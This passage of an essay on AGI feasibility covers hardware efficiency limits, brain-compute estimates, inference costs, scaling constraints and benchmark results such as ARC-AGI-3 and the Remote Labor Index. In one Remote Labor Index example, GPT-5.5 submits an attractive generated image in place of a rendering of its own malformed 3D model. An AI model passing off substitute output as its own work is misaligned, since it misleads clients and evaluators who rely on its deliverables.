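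A transistor that holds a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy, and even a very lean circuit for multiplying two four-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors per multiplication. Wires are the harder problem, because their capacitance per metre hardly changes as engineers shrink them and they probably already account for most of the power that chips use.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and sampled many combinations. Their central estimate is a ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a sixteen-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy and the ceiling for those is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. By this estimate, efficiency could improve about 207-fold, with a range of about 40-fold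 to about 1,000-fold at one standard deviation either way.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, reports in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that the energy efficiency of AI chips improved by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 22 years, so silicon would reach its efficiency limit in the mid-2040s.

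This limit applies to only one technology. Ho and colleagues leave out chips that compute with light or analogue signals, chips that calculate inside their own memory, and reversible computers. Reversible computers matter most in principle, because Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased any could go below that minimum, though nobody has built a practical one.

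### How much computation the brain does

Whether a 207-fold gain is enough depends on how much computation AGI needs, and the brain is the only working example of general intelligence. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does.

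One is to add up the signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Neurons fire between once every ten seconds and once a second on average, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer can reproduce the effect of each signal with 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is

(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

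Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, such as the early stages of vision, measure how much computation the machine needs for it, and scale up to the whole brain. The other two methods look for bounds. One uses Landauer's principle: if every FLOP requires erasing at least one bit, a brain running on 20 watts can't do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The other starts from how much information the parts of the brain can send one another, since a computer that moves data too slowly can't use its processors fully. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* contains notes on the last two methods from Carlsmith's conversations with Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

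In the summary Open Philanthropy published, Carlsmith writes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both estimates assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

Higher estimates, from 10²⁰ to 10²¹, come from counting more of what goes on inside each cell. A neuron's branches process signals before they reach the cell body, and the molecules in a synapse change all the time. A simulation that updated 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second, with 100 to 1,000 operations for each update, would need

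10¹⁵ × 10³ × (10² to 10³) = 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s

The disagreement is mostly about whether a person's abilities depend on all this detail. Carlsmith thinks the brain's slower chemical signals add little to the total. For comparison, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take a huge number of operations for each sum, but someone who knows arithmetic could write a program that gets the same answers with a handful. Nobody yet understands what the brain computes well enough to do the same for it.

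This makes brain emulation less reassuring as a fallback, because it needs the most hardware of any method. If machine learning fails and engineers have to copy the brain without understanding it, they won't know which details they can leave out, so they will need hardware closer to the high figure.

### The price of an hour of work

The largest AI data centre in spring 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, drew 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That comes to $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100. Ho and colleagues suggest a useful life of five years, or 43,800 hours, and an industrial electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. One H100 then costs

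$50,000 / 43,800 + 1.6 × $0.10 ≈ $1.30 an hour

A customer who rents the chip also pays for staff, financing and the owner's profit, so suppose the rent is $2.

| Computation for one human-equivalent | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | $2 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | $200 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1,000,000 | $2 million |

Every row uses the same chip at the same price. At the low end, an hour of machine work costs less than almost any hourly wage in a rich country. At the high end, running one machine worker takes a data centre bigger than New Carlisle was then. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026. Those chips could run about 15 million machine workers on the low estimate and 15 on the high one.

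Knowledge about chips alone therefore can't settle whether AGI would be affordable, because the amount of computation the software might need varies a million-fold, more than the price of hardware does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined a distribution for software needs with one for hardware progress and estimated a 16% chance that inference would be cheap enough by 2043. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a middling case in which each remotely controlled robot needs 10,000 high-end chips. Each robot would then cost $20,000 an hour to run, too much for work such as stacking shelves.

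The table also assumes that every chip runs at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and inference often uses less than a tenth of their capacity. At 5% of capacity, an hour of work that costs $2 in the table would cost $40, which is less than a lawyer's hourly rate but more than a cleaner's.

Even the most demanding estimate, 10²¹ operations a second, doesn't permanently rule out running a human-equivalent hour on silicon. If chips reached the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for silicon, and if four-bit arithmetic were precise enough, that rate would take about 210 kilowatts, and the electricity would cost $21 an hour. The chips themselves would also have to become far cheaper.

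A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* reached a similar figure by a different method, claiming that a machine as able as a brain could use 10,000 times as much energy and still have an electricity bill below the minimum wage in many countries. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be $20 an hour, so "many countries" is an overstatement, though $20 is well within the range of professional pay. The post itself argues that energy costs and diminishing returns would stop an AI from improving itself explosively, but transformative AGI doesn't require explosive self-improvement.

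### Whether chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and an expert on running large models efficiently, thinks hardware has little room left to improve. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who believe in AGI forget that computation is physical.

1. A chip has to move data as well as calculate, and moving data gets more expensive with distance. Smaller transistors make calculation cheap but help much less with memory, which already fills almost all of a chip's area.
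2. Each further step of progress costs exponentially more than the one before.
3. For years, better chips absorbed that rising cost. But their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and since then manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits.
4. These features have run out, and better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027. That leaves one or two more years of scaling.
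5. AGI would have to do physical work too, and data about the physical world cost too much to collect.

Dettmers is right that manufacturers can't keep cutting the number of bits used to represent each number. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves a lot of energy, but there is very little left to cut below 4. His point about memory also reveals a weakness in the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who counted mainly the short wires inside the calculating units rather than the long ones that lead to memory. Their 207-fold gain is therefore optimistic about moving data to and from memory, which is the problem Dettmers raises.

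Evidence from 2026 still shows improvement. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter than in the second, while the chips' total computing power doubled, because newer chips are more powerful. It also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If data movement had already become a hard barrier, useful capacity should have grown more slowly than raw power. Dettmers could reply that these are the last gains from better racks and faster memory, which he predicted would last until 2027.

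Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed and that inference often uses less than 10%. He adds that existing models were trained on old hardware, so the results of the newest clusters have yet to appear, and that AI already helps with hard work such as writing software for the chips.

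This is a good answer to the claim that progress has nearly ended, but the possible gain is limited. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, which is about one year of growth at the recent rate for training runs. Developers can also make this gain only once, like the gains that Dettmers lists.

A bigger gap in Dettmers's argument is between his last two conclusions. Even if scaling stops in 2027, AGI is out of reach only if it needs more computation than the machines of 2027 provide, and his essay doesn't estimate how much it needs. He does argue that human intelligence is at a physical limit, because a mother's gut couldn't supply a larger brain in the womb along with her own. But that limit doesn't apply to data centres. New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts would power 55 million human brains.

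In an older forecast, posted around 2020 under the name tim_dettmers when he was a doctoral student, Dettmers argued that the brain packs in far more computation than any silicon chip could, because a chip that dense would overheat and be impossible to manufacture. He thought adding more chips wouldn't close the gap, since signals can't travel faster than light and large networks of chips waste much of their power. He expected about a hundredfold improvement from hardware and perhaps another ten- to hundredfold from neural networks that spread better across many chips. He also dismissed growing a brain biologically, because our instruments are too big to measure so many tightly packed proteins.

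The remaining option was quantum computers, which he estimated could overtake ordinary computers in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037 if the resources needed to correct their errors grow slowly enough. His probability for AGI therefore peaked between 2035 and 2037. He predicted that AGI would never be built if quantum computing failed.

Much of this forecast depends on his definition. He required a system that never makes "silly" mistakes a competent person would avoid, and said that if such mistakes were allowed and the system only had to beat people on average, his forecast would be close to a more conventional one. Transformative AGI could meet that looser standard, since an employer may well accept a few silly mistakes from a worker who is cheap and quick. The forecast also depends on estimates at the high end of Carlsmith's range being correct, because he assumes that AGI needs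 the brain's full density of computation.

Dettmers still thinks AI is useful. When he and Fu discussed their disagreement on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, his advice was to use AI agents or be left behind.

### Power, chips, data and delays

Developers could also run short of hardware that is physically possible to build. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI investigated how large a training run companies could carry out by 2030 if money were no obstacle, and examined four constraints.

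| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Present networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

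Epoch AI estimated that hardware limits would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, eight-bit arithmetic to double that again, and training to last three times as long, which together spread the load by a factor of 24:

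27 megawatts × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts

That is more than any aluminium smelter uses, but only about 0.5% of US generating capacity. A company that wants more power can pay for gas or solar plants, which take three to five years to build.

Data affect training computation differently from power because developers enlarge the model along with the data. Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so it grows with about the square of the data. The top of Epoch AI's range for data is fifty times the bottom and supports about 3,000 times as much computation.

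Communication delays limit how fast a model can be trained. A model processes data through many layers in order, and its chips must exchange results during this process. Developers can keep the chips busy during these delays by processing more examples at once, but beyond a certain batch size, the extra examples improve the model very little. Training a larger model then takes more sequential steps, and adding chips can't shorten them. Faster networks or different layouts could raise this limit.

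Two years later, companies are building at roughly the pace this study required. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's total, nearly four years after Grok 4's release in mid-2025.

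Single sites have grown too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, which suggests that computation per watt is rising.

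Meta plans a site called Hyperion with the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. In eight-bit arithmetic an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed for 300 days, or 2.6 × 10⁷ seconds, the site could perform

3.7 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

If Meta builds the site on time and uses all of it for one training run, this would be within a factor of three of the 2030 estimate, two years early and at a single site.

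Training runs can't keep growing at this pace, however. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the computing power used in training runs grows fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the share of the world's supply that one run needs doubles every year. A run that takes 1% of the supply today would take about a third in five years. Around 2030, training runs will have to slow towards the growth rate of the supply.

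AI companies also have to divide their computing power between training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that, as a result, Anthropic tightened usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant surged. The shortage makes experiments more expensive for now, but it also gives chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand.

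Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth on present trends is feasible until the end of the decade, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that spending can't keep growing at this rate beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success, and that natural text for training will run out at about the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in computation would then take until about 2050.

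### The cost of scaling reinforcement learning

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much computing power further gains might require.

Ord used OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models to compare the gains from more thinking and more training. Giving a finished model 100 times as much computation to think with raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores only half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, so the same improvement would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

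He then compared this with ordinary training, where each new generation of GPT models used about 100 times the computation of the one before. Other researchers had estimated that a 100-fold increase in training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in thinking at the time of use. To get the same jump from reinforcement learning alone, a developer would need

1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much

Early increases in reinforcement learning were affordable because it began as a tiny part of the cost of training. Once it accounts for about half of that cost, another tenfold increase makes training more than five times as expensive. If the computation available for reinforcement learning grew 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of new chips does, a million-fold increase would take about 15 years.

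These numbers are based on a few charts from one company, largely about one kind of mathematics problem, and on the assumption that the methods stay the same. Better methods could make the slope steeper. *Slowdown After 2028* raises a related worry that this training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, a problem that more computation may not fix.

Even on Ord's numbers, the result is a longer wait.

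### Which limits could last

Shortages of power and chips are temporary. The stock of human writing is finite, but robots, experiments and other models can produce new data. Communication delays depend partly on the speed of light, but also on network designs, which engineers can change. All of these limits could easily delay transformative AGI past 2043 without preventing it.

The limits of silicon are more durable, and Landauer's minimum applies permanently to any machine that erases information. Neither is a barrier if matching the brain's computation takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it takes 10²¹, the cost of electricity alone would make the machine far too expensive until about the mid-2040s, when silicon might approach its limits.

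For hardware to prevent transformative AGI permanently, the requirement would have to be extreme, nobody could ever find software that gets by with less, and no technology after silicon could ever become cheap enough. A reader might give the first of these 10%, in line with Carlsmith's upper tail, and each of the others 30% if the ones before it hold:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 1%

The two figures of 30% are guesses about all future engineering. They should probably not be much higher, because the human brain already achieves general intelligence on 20 watts, and a sufficiently good machine only has to come within a factor of thousands of that efficiency.

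## Tests of whether AI systems generalise

Machine learning is the method most likely to produce AGI, but its critics have long doubted that it can generalise to tasks unlike those in the training data. If language models only recombine their training data, they should do well on familiar exams but badly on new kinds of problem, and more training of the same sort wouldn't help much.

Tests give stronger evidence when models pass than when they fail. A model that does something critics said it never would has removed that particular obstacle, but when a model fails, nobody can tell from the score whether the failure will last six months or forever.

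### Puzzles that resist memorisation

The best-known tests of generalisation come from François Chollet, an AI researcher who published the first set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and every puzzle is different, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

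Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the early scores. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, developers made language models much larger, but the models did poorly on the puzzles, and those that answer without reasoning first still do. Results improved in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

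ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best commercial model scored 37.6% at the end of that year (ARC Prize, 2025). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*).

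Some critics correctly said that bigger models alone wouldn't solve these puzzles. A new way of training and using language models solved them within two years, so the critics who concluded that language models never would were wrong.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible moves, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to work out both by experimenting and plan a way to win. Later levels add new mechanisms or combine old ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, to limit how much general knowledge helps.

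*VISTA* (2026) reports that the foundation tested the games on 486 members of the public, ten to a game. A game qualified if at least two of its ten players finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, but a typical person might well get stuck on several. In *Game2Player* (2026), a separate benchmark from November, first-time players had ten minutes per attempt and succeeded 51.8% of the time.

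ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. The human figure comes from a fairly good first-time player. If she needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more. A score of 63% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 63% of the games. A model that finished every level but used 26% more moves than the human baseline would also score 63%.

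When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave even lower launch scores, when the ARC Prize Foundation was comparing models with the second-best of ten players.) In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that result both scandalously good and scandalously bad, and guessed that models would reach the maximum score by the end of the year. Opus 5 scored 30.2% later in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

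### Two scores for the same model

The same page from ARC Prize also gives Astra a score of 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. On the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. On the second, the Provider Adapter, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and OpenAI's software condensed the older parts of long sessions.

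Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% are results of two different tests, though many reports compare them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had made the comparison itself. The fair comparison on the standard harness is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the official set-up understated its models' performance. Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own run with retained reasoning and condensed context, which makes that score the closest match for Astra's 99.9%.

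The higher score is legitimate, though, and arguably the better guide to what Astra can do at work, since an employer would also use whatever settings work best. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. Gains from such harnesses may not generalise. With one made by hand for a few of the games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. Astra's adapter had no such game-specific help.

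It is a worse guide to whether that work would be affordable. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra therefore cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who finished it.

### Practice for the test

The rise in scores might partly reflect training on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning still assigned each number its correct ARC colour. A developer could also have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, so that new test puzzles would closely resemble those the model had already seen.

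Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 output the hidden rules of a conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One private test can't establish what Anthropic trained on, but these results are consistent with training aimed at games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

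*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compares what 64 people said while thinking aloud over the 25 public games with the written reasoning of AI systems on the same games. The AI systems correctly described a mechanism before seeing it operate in 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 4% for people. Practice on similar games or broad knowledge of games could explain the difference. Both groups also made mistakes and recovered, whereas a system that only replayed memorised solutions would have no false conclusions to correct. In successful runs, people corrected 11 of 15 false conclusions about the rules and the AI systems corrected 451 of 593, about three quarters in each case.

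Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a further concern that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This objection is weaker for the 62.7% score, because the standard harness gives every model the same minimal conditions. Both of Astra's scores also come from games that were hidden from the public and deliberately unlike the published ones.

Landgrebe and Smith also reject benchmark scores as evidence against their claim that AGI is impossible. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, including tests that rejected working repairs, and also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

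These two faults distort scores in opposite directions, since memorised solutions raise them and tests that reject good work lower them. The audit is a good reason to ignore the benchmark, but it doesn't show that models are worse at programming than they seem. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that was not public. Leading models scored about 23% on it at release, against more than 70% on the older test. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

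Their broader point is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a model has already seen a test's answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to do so. Scores on hidden tests and new tasks therefore deserve much more weight than scores on public tests.

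### Longer jobs and real clients

Even an honest score on puzzles leaves out most of what makes a job hard. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It gives models tasks, mainly in software, for which it knows how long a skilled person takes, and then fits a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With b = 1 and a horizon of four hours, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

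METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and more than five hours for Opus 4.5, from late 2025. METR later cut its recent estimates by up to a fifth. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. When a model passes nearly every task, the results cannot distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

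The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance jobs, such as modelling an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree surgeon. Its 240 projects were worth more than $140,000 in total and took professionals over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. At the index's release, the best system met this standard on 6 projects (2.5%). Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 met it on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a fast rise, but clients would still have turned down the AI's work on about five projects in six.

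The cost is closer to a human's than in the ARC games. An average project was worth about $580, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. But a client who spent $150 on every attempt and could use 15.8% of the results would pay

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

for each usable one, before paying anyone to check the work. (The true figure is lower where attempts cost less than the limit.) Checking is hard to automate, too. An AI judge passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, when human judges passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a rendering of its own malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice.

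On these projects, AI success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the time a professional needed increases, so METR's curve fits badly and gives no meaningful time horizon. Models finish in minutes some coding projects that take people hours, yet can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how close models are to doing other kinds of work.

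The Center for AI Safety thinks operating professional software is among the models' weakest skills. This weakness may be temporary, since Astra, a later model, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. But Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on the index wouldn't mean AI could automate whole professions, because every project comes with a clear brief and the necessary files. Much of a designer's job, for example, is finding out what the client wants.

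Evidence from work tasks suggests that AI progress isn't confined to a few subjects. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how well models did more than 6,000 work tasks. The evaluations showed broad, continuous improvement and few sudden jumps. If some types of work were permanently beyond language models, the improvement might have been patchier. However, the study included only text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do.

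Open-ended research is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't support a general conclusion, but they fit the ARC Prize Foundation's explanation for the uneven abilities of current models. The Foundation says these models can automate a field when their training covers the field's knowledge and an exact check can tell them whether an answer is right. Software tests provide such a check for programs, but there is no similar check for whether a finding is worth publishing.

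If the foundation is right, AI will spread field by field, as companies find it worth paying for the data and the checks. That could take a very long time for small or poorly paid occupations. This slow spread would delay transformative AGI, but would prevent it permanently only if those costs never came down.

### Physical work and learning on the job

All these tests take place on a computer, so Astra's scores don't affect LeCun's objection about cars and robots. ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player to move, because its designers wanted to test reasoning, not reflexes. In *Game2Player*, people played in real time, but the testers paused the game for the models at every step. A robot carrying a tray through a crowded restaurant would have to react in real time. The contest's definition of transformative AGI includes physical work, which is the largest part of the claim that current tests leave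 open.

They also reveal little about learning on the job. A new employee improves for months and remembers what she learned. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns at work has to go into its notes or temporary memory. Astra was the same model in both harnesses, and keeping more of its own reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, so better storage can evidently make up for some of what fixed models lack. But an ARC game takes a person minutes, and an agent on the Remote Labor Index has at most 24 hours, so it is still unknown whether stored notes could replace a year's experience in a job.

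### The record of predicted obstacles

People who expect AGI often reply to sceptics that every obstacle named so far has fallen. Several haven't.

| Prediction | When | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up language models won't solve their core problems (Marcus) | 2022 | Stands in part |
| Large language models are a dead end for AGI (Chollet) | 2024 | Undecided |
| The best model will score 14% on a set of hard coding problems in 2026 (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) | Late 2025 | Failed: a model scored 33% soon after the survey |
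| AI will need more moves than people to solve new games (ARC Prize) | Before March 2026 | Failed in September 2026 |

The last failed prediction is the most informative, because ARC Prize had designed a test around it. ARC Prize expected that even a model able to solve the games would need far more exploration than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

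The coding forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the set contained only 15 problems. A forecast of 14% meant about two solved problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts were also predicting how quickly models would improve, since they expected 33% by the end of 2030 and never claimed that the problems would stay unsolved.

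Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet made his prediction on a podcast. Language models that reason step by step have since mastered his first two tests. He could answer that this reasoning was what had been missing, and that plain language models were indeed a dead end. The prediction is too vague to settle until someone builds AGI or gives up trying.

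Marcus has a better record than his opponents usually allow. He predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and R&D World reports that its launch met considerable backlash. He has also argued since 1998 that neural networks often go wrong outside the range of their training. Unreliability remains a problem. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the model had the best result yet on a test of factual recall that also tracks made-up answers, but it scored only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. However, models went from almost no points to most of the available points in six months on ARC-AGI-3, which was about as direct a test of behaviour in unfamiliar situations as anyone had built.

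### How far to change one's mind

Let O be the hypothesis that machine learning has a lasting obstacle to generality, one that no further work on the method will remove. Suppose someone starts by giving O a 20% chance. Then a model matches people at unfamiliar games. She thinks this result had a probability of 0.3 if O is true and 0.8 if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

P(O | result) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.70 ≈ 9%

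These inputs are invented, and the contamination debate is largely about the 0.3, the chance that a model passes the test even if there is an obstacle. Someone who thinks developers can train a model to pass almost any test, even if there is an obstacle, might raise that figure to 0.6. The same result would then lower her probability of an obstacle only from 20% to 16%.

She might want to repeat the calculation for every obstacle that has fallen, but this would go badly wrong if she left out those still standing. Suppose critics named five obstacles in advance, three have fallen and two haven't. For simplicity, treat the five as independent and use 0.3 and 0.8 for each. An enthusiast who mentions only the three that fell would get

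(0.2 × 0.3³) / (0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.8 × 0.8³) ≈ 1.3%

Counting all five gives

(0.2 × 0.3³ × 0.7²) / (0.2 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) ≈ 14%

The two missing obstacles make a tenfold difference. The results also aren't independent, because the same few models and training methods overcame several obstacles at once, so three successes by Astra are weaker evidence than three by unrelated methods.

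Sceptics can underestimate progress by counting the tasks that current models fail. Researchers design new benchmarks around whatever current models can't do, so there will always be new failures to cite, even if models are improving at everything. A fair count should include only obstacles that someone wrote down beforehand, preferably with dates.

Lowering the probability of O from 20% to 14% lowers the chance that nobody ever finds a workable method from 4% to about 3%, assuming there is still a 20% chance that brain emulation and every other method would fail too.

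## Economic evidence from AI in use

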